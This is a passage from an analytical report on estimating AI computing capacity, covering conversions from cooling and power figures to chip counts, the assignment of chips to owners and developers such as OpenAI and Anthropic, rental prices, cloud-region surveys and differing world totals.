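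Permits give details that images can't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. It can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Many operators install enough backup for the whole site, in which case the generators' total capacity is a good estimate of the site's peak power. But some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup, so an estimate based on generators alone would be too low for them.

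Documents about planned buildings can be out of date by the time an analyst reads them. For example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Other plans proceed largely as expected. When the survey started, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, in Memphis, to be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. A year later, its estimate was 1.475 million. Epoch AI forecast the construction successfully, but the similarity of the two figures is only weak evidence that either is accurate, because both come from Epoch AI's own models.

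### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can hold. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is multiplication:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ heat factor

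facility power = IT power × cooling overhead

The heat factor is a little above 1 because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. The cooling overhead is the whole site's peak power divided by the computing equipment's peak power. Epoch AI assumes an overhead of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. It has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and a permit gives the flow of cooling water. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling:

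- from the fans: 210.5 megawatts
- from the permit: 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power. With Google's overhead of 1.2, the building's IT power is therefore between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

The method can fail badly if the analyst misidentifies the cooling equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The method can't estimate Amazon's standard buildings at all because they have no obvious fans outside, although each can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

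Epoch AI compares several sources where possible. It has six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including company statements, chip counts and the cooling model. Their estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Relying only on the highest estimate would have given a figure 29% higher.

Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Its predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values that Epoch AI could find, but this range overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same values. For the survey as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site listed at 500 megawatts of IT power probably has between 360 and 700.

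If the errors at 100 equally large sites were independent, their estimated total would be within about 3% or 4% of the true total four times out of five. The real error is probably much larger, because many of the estimates use the same cooling model and assumed overheads.

### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips a site can power is:

chips = facility power ÷ (power per chip with its server × cooling overhead)

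An accelerator's power rating leaves out the processors, memory and fans in its server, and the switches and storage that servers share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an H100 with its share of the server at 1,275 watts. Adding 14% for the rest of the computing equipment brings the total to about 1,450 watts, roughly twice the chip's own rating of 700 watts.

The table applies that 14% to each NVIDIA chip. The last column is the important one for converting power into compute.

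| Chip | IT power per chip, watts | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 930 | 0.32 | 340 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,450 | 1.00 | 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 870 | 0.66 | 750 |
| B200 in a GB200 rack | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| B300 in a GB300 rack | 2,220 | 2.53 | 1,140 |

Suppose a company that isn't a hyperscaler has a site with 100 megawatts of facility power and a cooling overhead of 1.4:

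- H100s: 100 million ÷ (1,450 × 1.4) ≈ 49,000 chips, or 49,000 H100e
- GB200 racks: 100 million ÷ (2,090 × 1.4) ≈ 34,000 chips, or 86,000 H100e

The second site has 30% fewer chips but 76% more compute. If the 100 megawatts were IT power instead of total facility power, both results would be 40% higher. Press reports often don't specify which kind of power they mean, so an analyst should calculate the results for each before choosing.

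Pilz and colleagues use the same relationship in reverse to estimate power from chips. Instead of adding up the server's parts, they multiply the chip's rating by 2.03, and they assume a cooling overhead of 1.10 for AI sites in 2025. For Colossus in March 2025:

200,000 × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 megawatts

The 300 megawatts quoted for Colossus comes from this calculation, so it is an estimate of peak demand, not a meter reading. Dividing it by the power per chip cannot confirm the figure of 200,000 chips, because that figure was used to calculate it. Owners reported a power figure for only 15% of the machines in the dataset.

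The TOP500's H100 and H200 machines draw about 1.06 kilowatts per chip while running the HPL benchmark. That figure is suitable for interpreting a measured load, but it needs correcting before it is applied to a site's capacity. Pilz and colleagues found that peak power was on average 1.5 times the power listed in the TOP500, which implies about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, fairly close to the 1.45 in the table. Dividing a site's IT capacity by 1.06 instead of 1.45 would overestimate the number of chips by 37%.

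When nobody has disclosed which chips a site contains, Epoch AI assumes they are the ones its owner was buying one quarter before the site opened. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, that means a mixture of TPU v6e and v7. This assumption can be wrong for a single building even when it is right for the company as a whole, and it makes the survey partly dependent on estimates of chip sales.

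Chips differ enough in compute per megawatt that the biggest sites can rank differently by power and by compute. On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first by power, with 1,037 megawatts, but third by compute, with 818,000 H100e. That is 790 H100e per megawatt, close to the value for Trainium2. Abilene had less power, at 824 megawatts, but more compute, at 1.02 million H100e. Its 1,240 H100e per megawatt is as expected from Blackwell chips.

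### The survey's total and its coverage

ITPro attributed 15.8 million H100e to known sites, which is almost certainly right because the figure fits this survey. In late November, the survey covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Dividing 15.8 million H100e by that power gives about 1,050 H100e per megawatt, a plausible value for a mix of Hopper chips, Blackwell chips and TPUs.

Three days later, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. At the same ratio, they contain about 16.4 million H100e. The three new sites added little. Most of the extra 0.6 gigawatts came from Colossus 2, which went from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, and Meta's Prometheus, which had not been among the five largest sites and gained at least 200 megawatts. These totals rise in steps as researchers record new buildings, so a change over a few days or weeks is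 poor evidence of how fast construction is going.

Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December the survey covered 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a 90% range of 30–79%. Dividing the survey's 16.4 million H100e by 46% gives a world total of about 36 million, and the ends of the range give 21 and 55 million. Epoch AI obtained the 46% by comparing the survey with its figures for chip sales, so the division only recovers those figures and doesn't provide an independent estimate of the world's compute.

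The survey's coverage has also grown. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an analysis by Epoch AI, gives 5.2 million H100e at the end of March 2026, or 26% of the world total. The survey's total therefore tripled in about eight months, but coverage rose 1.8-fold in roughly the same period, which leaves growth of about 1.7-fold after correcting for coverage. A trend fitted to the survey's published totals would reflect Epoch AI's hiring and research as well as the industry's construction.

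The survey misses some kinds of data centre more than others. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could add up to a lot of compute. Epoch AI also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, which are likely to have older chips with less compute per megawatt. It sets a lower size threshold outside the United States to improve the geographical balance. This makes the list more useful for studying particular countries, but it gives countries outside the United States a larger share than a single threshold would.

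China remains the largest gap in coverage. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, only three of the 86 sites in an earlier edition were Chinese. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises a study of one informative case, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The site has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which would be around 80,000 H100e. But three sites are far too few to estimate China's share of the world total, however carefully researchers measure each one.

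### OpenAI's gigawatts

Sometimes a company publishes the power of its whole fleet, which avoids having to find the sites. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these into H100e:

| End of year | Power, gigawatts | H100e | Watts per H100e | H100e per megawatt added that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
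| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 1,940 | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1,550 | 710 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1,090 | 1,040 |

OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold from 2023 to 2025 while its electrical power grew only 9.5-fold, because it added newer chips that do more calculations per watt. An analyst who applied 2023's figure of 1,940 watts per H100e to 2025 would have estimated 980,000 H100e, 44% below Epoch AI's estimate.

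The last column shows this more directly. The ratio for the megawatts added in 2024 is almost that of H100s, and the 2025 ratio is between the H100's and Blackwell's. This pattern follows from Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips as NVIDIA's sales, so it is not evidence about OpenAI's purchases. Epoch AI assumed this because OpenAI mostly uses NVIDIA chips and rents them on long contracts. For example, if NVIDIA sold 1 million H100s and 1 million A100s in a year, and these needed 1,500 and 1,000 watts each, Epoch AI would attribute 60% of the megawatts OpenAI added that year to H100s.

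The H100e figures therefore come from the power figures and an assumed mix of chips, so we can't use one series to check the other. We learn more about NVIDIA's product range than about OpenAI from the watts per H100e.

The assumed mix of chips depends on how long a chip takes to start operating after it appears in NVIDIA's accounts. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. With a longer delay, fewer of the chips running at the end of 2025 are Blackwells, so the same gigawatts supply less compute. Uncertainty about the delay alone can move the estimate by about 16% in either direction.

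Rounding matters most for the early years. A reported 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and 0.6 could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65, so the apparent tripling in 2024 could have been growth of anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold. For 2025, the range narrows to between 2.8-fold and 3.5-fold because the numbers are larger.

The gigawatt figures for OpenAI could refer to IT power or facility power, and this is a larger source of uncertainty than rounding. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they refer to IT power, which needs no adjustment for cooling. If they refer to facility power with an overhead of 1.4, OpenAI had 1.36 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2025 and about 1.25 million H100e. Epoch AI argues that the technology industry more often quotes IT power, and that assuming facility power would give a surprisingly low total. The second argument is reasonable, but it relies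 on other estimates that make the total look low, so an analyst who uses it can't then cite the resulting H100e as support for those estimates.

Given these uncertainties, Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. A better check uses spending instead of power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. From these amounts and the rental prices of the time, Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, 6% below the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, with a range of 297,000 to 773,000. This is about 30% more than the power-based estimate, which still falls within that range.

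The spending-based and power-based estimates for 2025 agree, which supports both, since the spending and power figures come from separate reports. But the agreement is partly luck, because each method has an uncertainty of at least 25% in either direction. Both estimates also depend on the same choice about whether to count the servers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers.

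### Electricity statistics

Electricity statistics cover the data centres that site surveys miss, but they don't separate AI from other uses. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, an increase of 17%. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year.) By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025.

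Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power of the chips it tracks at more than 10 gigawatts, without servers or cooling. To include these, Epoch AI multiplies by 2.5 and gets about 30 gigawatts for all the AI chips sold up to 2025. That multiplier is slightly high compared with the factors in Epoch AI's own survey of sites, which are 1.74 for servers and other computing equipment and 1.2–1.4 for cooling. Those factors would give 25–29 gigawatts for the same chips.

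To get from capacity to energy, one also has to know how hard the equipment works. Epoch AI writes that data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Suppose the power needs of the world's AI chips tripled each year, as OpenAI's did, and rose steadily within the year:

- 2024: from 3.3 to 10 gigawatts, 6.7 on average, or 35–47 terawatt-hours
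- 2025: from 10 to 30 gigawatts, 20 on average, or 105–140 terawatt-hours

AI would then have used between 20% and 30% of the IEA's total for 2025. Its use would have grown by at least 70 terawatt-hours, the entire increase the IEA reports, leaving no growth for other computing. That is possible but doubtful. More likely, some of the chips were still in warehouses, or total power grew more slowly than OpenAI's. The exercise shows little more than that the two sets of figures are compatible in size, because small changes in the assumptions change AI's share a lot.

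Total electricity use is a weak guide to AI compute mainly because it includes other workloads. Websites, storage, company databases and video still used most of the electricity in this calculation. If AI use triples from a tenth of the total and everything else stays the same, the total rises by only 20%. A 5% fall in the other workloads would offset almost a quarter of that increase.

Even at a site that runs only AI, compute can grow without more electricity as chips become more efficient. If an owner replaces H100s with GB200 racks and keeps the site's IT power at 100 megawatts, compute rises from 69,000 to 121,000 H100e while the electricity bill stays about the same. Compute has also grown faster than power at the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for compute every seven, which is 2.3-fold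 and 3.3-fold growth per year. An analyst who assumed that compute grew at the same rate as power would therefore miss about 30% of the compute after one year and half of it after two.

Cooling has improved as well. The 2024 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, cited by Pilz and colleagues, gives an average overhead of 1.43 for all American data centres in 2023 and 1.14 for specialised AI facilities. Moving servers from an average building to a specialised one would cut their electricity use by 20%. These annual averages suit calculations based on energy. For calculations based on capacity, the overhead should be somewhat higher, because cooling equipment has to handle the hottest days. Google's overhead averaged 1.09 in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes it peaks at 1.2.

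Idle capacity has the opposite effect from efficiency. A company that uses only half of its chips will report using far less energy than its hardware could consume, so energy use, like any measure of work done, understates the company's computing capacity.

Energy reporting by individual sites could remove some of this uncertainty. A 2024 European Commission regulation requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report each year on installed IT power, the energy used by the whole site and by the computing equipment, water use, reused waste heat, renewable energy, server capacity, storage and data traffic. The purpose is to compare efficiency, so operators don't have to list their accelerators. The Commission publishes only figures combined across sites.

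Suppose such a report gives only a site's annual electricity use, 1 terawatt-hour, which is an average load of 114 megawatts. If the site runs at 60–80% of capacity, its total power capacity is 143–190 megawatts, and dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.4 leaves 102–136 megawatts for the computing equipment. That is enough for 70,000–94,000 H100e if the site is full of H100s, or 123,000–165,000 if it is full of GB200 racks. If the report also gave the installed IT power, the analyst would not have to estimate load or cooling, but would still need to know which chips the site uses.

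## Working out who uses rented compute

A data centre's electricity use doesn't show whose models run there. A single rented chip can involve several companies, so counts of chips by owner, location and user differ.

### From NVIDIA to a developer

Suppose NVIDIA sells a B200 chip to Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that builds servers. NVIDIA records the revenue when it delivers the chip. Foxconn sells the finished server to CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI hardware. CoreWeave installs the server in Texas and rents it to Microsoft, which rents it to OpenAI. The chip's owner is CoreWeave, its location is Texas and its user is OpenAI.

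Such chains exist. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and offers it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If 100,000 chips took this route, an analyst could count them twice or more in several ways:

- by adding the servers that Foxconn shipped to the chips that NVIDIA sold
- by adding Microsoft's cloud capacity to CoreWeave's fleet
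- by adding OpenAI's compute to that of the cloud companies

Adding up CoreWeave's fleet, Microsoft's capacity and OpenAI's compute would count the same 100,000 chips three times. Adding up rental income would also count some money twice, because Microsoft passes part of what OpenAI pays it on to CoreWeave.

To avoid counting chips twice, the analyst assigns each chip one owner, one location and one user on a given date. The date matters because users change. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI. SpaceX's fleet had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. Counting the whole fleet as SpaceXAI's while also crediting Anthropic with Colossus 1 would count a fifth of it twice.

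### Assigning chips to owners

Epoch AI starts with its estimates of total chip sales and divides them among buyers. Custom accelerators are easy to assign, at least up to 2025, because all TPUs go to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon. NVIDIA has many customers and rarely names them, so its chips are harder to assign.

NVIDIA's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers, but many of these are server makers. Customers based in Taiwan provided about 20% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, and NVIDIA attributed 76% of their data-centre purchases to end customers in the United States and Europe. Statements on earnings calls are more useful because they seem to cover end customers. For the quarter to July 2025, NVIDIA said large cloud providers made up about 50% of data-centre revenue. For the quarter to January 2026, it said hyperscalers made up slightly over 50%.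 Hyperscalers here include Meta, which had no cloud business, so the cloud providers' share had fallen.

Financial analysts' estimates divide this half among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of NVIDIA's total revenue to Microsoft, and chip counts from the research firm Omdia suggest about 18%. Data-centre products made up 88% of revenue in 2024. With the sales figures for NVIDIA's fiscal 2025, Microsoft's purchases come to:

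- share of data-centre revenue: 18.5% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 21%
- spending on accelerators: $99.2 billion × 0.21 ≈ $20.8 billion
- share of revenue from chips other than the H20: $20.8 billion ÷ $86.3 billion ≈ 24%
- compute: 3.37 million H100e × 0.24 × 1.04 ≈ 840,000 H100e

The third step removes the H20, which American companies have no reason to buy. Without that step, the result would be about 13% lower. The factor of 1.04 accounts for the lower prices hyperscalers pay. If they make up half the market and get a discount of d, each dollar buys them (1 − 0.5d) ÷ (1 − d) times as many chips as it would at the average price. SemiAnalysis reports a discount of 5–10%, which gives a factor of 1.03 to 1.06.

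Buyers' filings then help check estimates of each buyer's share. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, NVIDIA's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, which is unlikely because AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. This check works less well for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on their own chips.

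A few owners publish enough data to make these steps unnecessary. CoreWeave, for example, disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. The table gives the results for the end of 2025. Its second row is the five hyperscalers' combined total (71% of a world total of 20 million) minus Google's and Meta's shares.

| Owner | H100e, million | 90% range |
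|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 4.3–5.9 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 6.9 | – |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 |
| CoreWeave, including chips awaiting installation | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | – |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 1 | – |

The estimated ranges for two owners can overlap even if it is fairly certain which owner has more compute. Epoch AI points out that an error in NVIDIA's total sales would raise or lower the estimates for Microsoft and Meta together, without changing which of them has more.

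### Why the hyperscalers' share varies

Published figures for the five hyperscalers' share range from about 60% to 71%. An Epoch AI analysis gives 63% for the first quarter of 2024 and 71% for the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives "over 70%". An Epoch AI newsletter gives about two-thirds for the same five companies, up from roughly 60% at the start of 2024. The newsletter's figures are three or four points lower at both dates, so growth cannot explain the difference. Rounding or a revision of the data is more likely.

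Another figure, around 60%, covers only NVIDIA's chips. The hyperscalers' share of all AI compute can be higher because they own every TPU and Trainium chip in the data. If the five companies own 60% of the 13 million H100e that NVIDIA had sold, they have 7.8 million H100e from NVIDIA. TPUs add 3.7 million, Amazon's chips about 1 million and AMD's about 0.8 million. The total of 13.3 million is 67% of the world's 20 million. A slightly larger share of NVIDIA's chips, or a slightly smaller world total, would raise that to 71%.

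Dropping Oracle or Meta from the group would also lower the share. Anyone quoting such a figure should therefore give the date, the companies and the chips it covers.

### Assigning compute to users

The procedure depends on how a developer gets its chips. If it rents them, the analyst looks for the power of its fleet or its spending on cloud computing and converts that into H100e. If it runs its own data centres, the analyst adds up the compute at each site. For a laboratory inside a larger company, the analyst starts with the parent's chips, subtracts any that aren't running yet, are rented to outsiders or are used by other divisions, and adds anything the laboratory rents elsewhere.

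Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

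The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's running compute depends on how long chips take to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share is therefore 38% with the shorter delay and 51% with the longer one.

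The estimate for OpenAI is based on the power figures it disclosed. The estimate for Anthropic is also based on power, but it relies on a weaker source, a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 chips used 52% of that power, at about 760 H100e per megawatt, and that NVIDIA's chips and TPUs used the rest, at 977. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e.

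Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, although the memo gives it about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Both sources may well be right, because faster growth and lower prices could explain the difference. Annual spending reflects the average fleet during the year, and Anthropic's fleet grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and OpenAI had 386,000. If each fleet grew at a steady rate through 2025, the averages were about 564,000 and 900,000. Anthropic would then have paid $1.38 per H100e-hour and OpenAI $2.07. A price one-third lower is plausible for a developer that relies heavily on Trainiums and TPUs.

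The two estimates also treat the cloud companies' own services differently. Customers can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and Anthropic's through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI counts the compute for these services in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. It tries to exclude such compute from OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for it and received only 20% of the revenue. Including it would add up to 25% to OpenAI's total, or about 440,000 H100e. Excluding it for Anthropic would remove roughly 10%. OpenAI's total is 1.5 times Anthropic's in the table, but the ratio would be about 1.6 with these services excluded for both developers and up to 1.8 with them included for both.

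### Compute inside Google and Meta

Google's total is far better known than DeepMind's part of it. Of the 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 69%, or 3.42 million, were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud that year. Some of that half still counts as DeepMind's, because businesses buy access to its Gemini models through the cloud division. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

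- DeepMind's share: 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46
- DeepMind's compute: 3.42 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Neither 35% nor 57% comes from a disclosure, and the outside evidence is hard to reconcile. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's compute. If the cloud division had half, only 10% would remain for Google's consumer chatbot, search, advertising and every other internal use. One of these figures may be wrong, or they may measure different things, since Google didn't say whether its "half" refers to chips, power or money.

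The top of DeepMind's range is 2.5 times the bottom, mostly because DeepMind's share of Google's compute is unknown. If Google's running fleet were exactly 3.42 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate of 32–67% for that share would give a range of 1.1 to 2.3 million. If Google instead published the share and it was 46%, uncertainty about the fleet and installation delays would leave a range of 1.2 to 2.1 million. Relative to its median, that range would still be wider than SpaceXAI's.

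SpaceXAI has no comparable split. Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 1 and 2 until the rental to Anthropic, and company statements give the number of chips in each. The main unknowns are how much compute SpaceXAI rented elsewhere and whether part of a second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running at the end of December. In its documentation, Epoch AI estimates a one-in-three chance that some of those chips were running. The median there is 635,000 H100e, slightly higher than the table's, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

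The estimate for Meta's laboratory has an even wider range than the one for DeepMind because Meta also uses large AI models to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that 1.72 million H100e of Meta's chips were running and that the laboratory used about half. Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes these recommendation systems, but the laboratory could still have received most of the AI spending. If 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% of the total went to the core business, the core business could have included all of the 30% not spent on AI. Recommendations would then have received only 21% of capital spending, or 30% of the AI part, leaving the other 70% of the AI part for the laboratory.

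### Rental prices

When a developer's spending is known, a rental price converts it into compute. Epoch AI used this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, and a growth curve through both totals puts spending at the turn of the year at a rate of $3.58 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100e-hour:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100e

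Using the 2024 total of $2.5 billion would have given 146,000, because that total reflects the average size of the fleet over a year in which it was growing.

The price has to match the contract and the date. One-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 in 2024. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis's surveys found hourly prices of $1.30 for an H100 on a long contract, $1.60 for an H200, $3.30 for a B200 in a GB200 rack and $3.96 for a B300 in a GB300 rack. Per H100e, these prices are between $1.30 and $1.60. An analyst can therefore convert spending on NVIDIA's chips to H100e without knowing the mix of chip models, which is an advantage over converting megawatts.

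Using an old price to convert spending into compute can give a badly wrong estimate, as contracts signed in 2026 show. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, presumably Blackwells with about 280,000 H100e. That works out to $4.50 per H100e-hour, about three times the 2025 survey prices. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that would rent 1.1 million H100e, most of SpaceX's fleet at the time. At $4.50, it would rent 380,000, or Colossus 1 plus about 100,000 H100e in Colossus 2, which fits the description of the deal much better.

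Researchers can also use rental prices to check an estimate of a provider's fleet. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave charged $2 an hour for Hopper chips and $3 for Blackwells, and that customers rented them 80% of the time. On those assumptions, the fleet Epoch estimated would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The match depends on the 80% assumption, since the same fleet would have earned about $6.2 billion if fully rented.

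Rental prices are little help in estimating how much compute is rented unless spending is also known. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, while the number of chips was also growing fast, so demand must have grown faster than supply.

### Surveys of cloud regions

Cloud providers publish which accelerators customers can rent in each "region", a geographic area with one or more of the provider's data centres, so researchers can map compute by country without any company's private data. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) used a census of large providers' regions to sort countries into three groups. Countries in the "Compute North" host accelerators suited to training models, those in the "Compute South" host accelerators better suited to running them, and "Compute Deserts" host no public cloud accelerators.

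Lehdonvirta and Wu developed the method further with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. The OECD uses the websites and server-ordering pages of nine providers to count their cloud regions. Together, these providers receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. A newer OECD version collects the data automatically and divides regions into availability zones, though a zone can still contain several data centres.

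These surveys count the regions where a chip is offered, but not how many chips each region has. If one country has three regions with 1,000 H100s each and another has a single region with 100,000, the first leads three to one in the survey but has 3% as many chips. The surveys also leave out clusters that aren't offered to the public, such as Meta's, and providers outside the nine, so a "desert" may still contain accelerators.

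Surveys are more reliable for questions about the type of chips and who controls them. A survey can show when a new generation of chips reaches a country and which companies offer it there. Lehdonvirta told TIME that a government can enforce its rules on AI infrastructure within its territory, and even a rough map is useful for that purpose. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a paper by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, also considers the nationality of the data centres' owners and of the chip vendors. A country's apparent independence depends on whether the analyst looks at location, owners or vendors, and none of these shows who rents the chips.

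### One country, three totals

Suppose a country has one university cluster and one region of an American cloud provider. A local cloud company keeps its chips in Norway, where electricity is cheap, and rents them to foreign customers. A local AI developer rents all its chips in the United States.

| Chips | H100e | By location | By ownership | By use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
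| American provider's region, one-sixth rented locally | 18,000 | 18,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Local cloud company's chips in Norway | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Developer's rented chips in the United States | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Country's total | – | 20,000 | 12,000 | 65,000 |

Counting compute by who uses it gives the largest total, but also the least secure, because the developer would lose access to most of that compute if its contract ended or the American government restricted rentals.

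It is also the hardest of the three to estimate. A survey of cloud regions would show the American provider's region but not its size, and would not show the developer's chips at all. If the developer reported spending $788 million a year on cloud computing, the analyst would estimate 60,000 H100e at a price of $1.50 an hour each, 45,000 at $2 and 20,000 at $4.50.

Real figures for the United States and China also depend on the definition. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate places 72% of AI compute in the United States. The American share by ownership is larger, since the five hyperscalers (71%), CoreWeave (4%) and SpaceXAI (3%) together own 78%. The gap is consistent with American companies putting some of their chips abroad, but it is only approximate because the two estimates use different methods. The American share of the world's hyperscale capacity, much of which doesn't serve AI, is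 lower, at 55% according to a Synergy Research Group estimate reported by CIO Dive.

Chinese companies own just over 5% of AI compute, according to Epoch AI, but this leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e brings the share to about 8.5%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI estimates is in China, based on customs data. China's share by use would also include the American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many they rent, and its ownership data counts the chips that Oracle rents to ByteDance as American-owned.

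## Combining the estimates into a growth trend

Published world totals for AI compute differ more than twofold, mostly because their dates and definitions differ. A company's or country's share of AI compute therefore depends on which total an analyst divides by.

| Estimate | Date | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales, first release | January 2026, with NVIDIA's data ending in October 2025 | chips delivered since 2022 | over 15 million H100e, over 10 GW of chip power |
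| Chip sales, later revision | end of 2025 | chips delivered since 2022 | about 20 million H100e |
| Power for the chips sold | end of 2025 | whole facilities at full load | about 30 GW |
| Running chips | end of 2025 | delivered chips minus those awaiting installation | 12–16 million H100e |
| Large sites | 30 November 2026 | chips at 99 known sites | about 16.4 million H100e, 15.7 GW of IT power |
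| Large sites, scaled up for coverage | early December 2026 | all running chips | about 36 million H100e (21–55 million) |
| TOP500 | November 2026 | machines with an HPL result | about 500,000 H100s |

All rows except the last are based on Epoch AI's data. The 15 million H100e for January 2026 is a worldwide total, while the 16.4 million for November counts only large sites, which held less than half of the world's stock by then. The survey's coverage rises slowly because the rest of the world's stock is growing too. Epoch AI put coverage at 44% in September, with 86 sites, and at 46% in early December.

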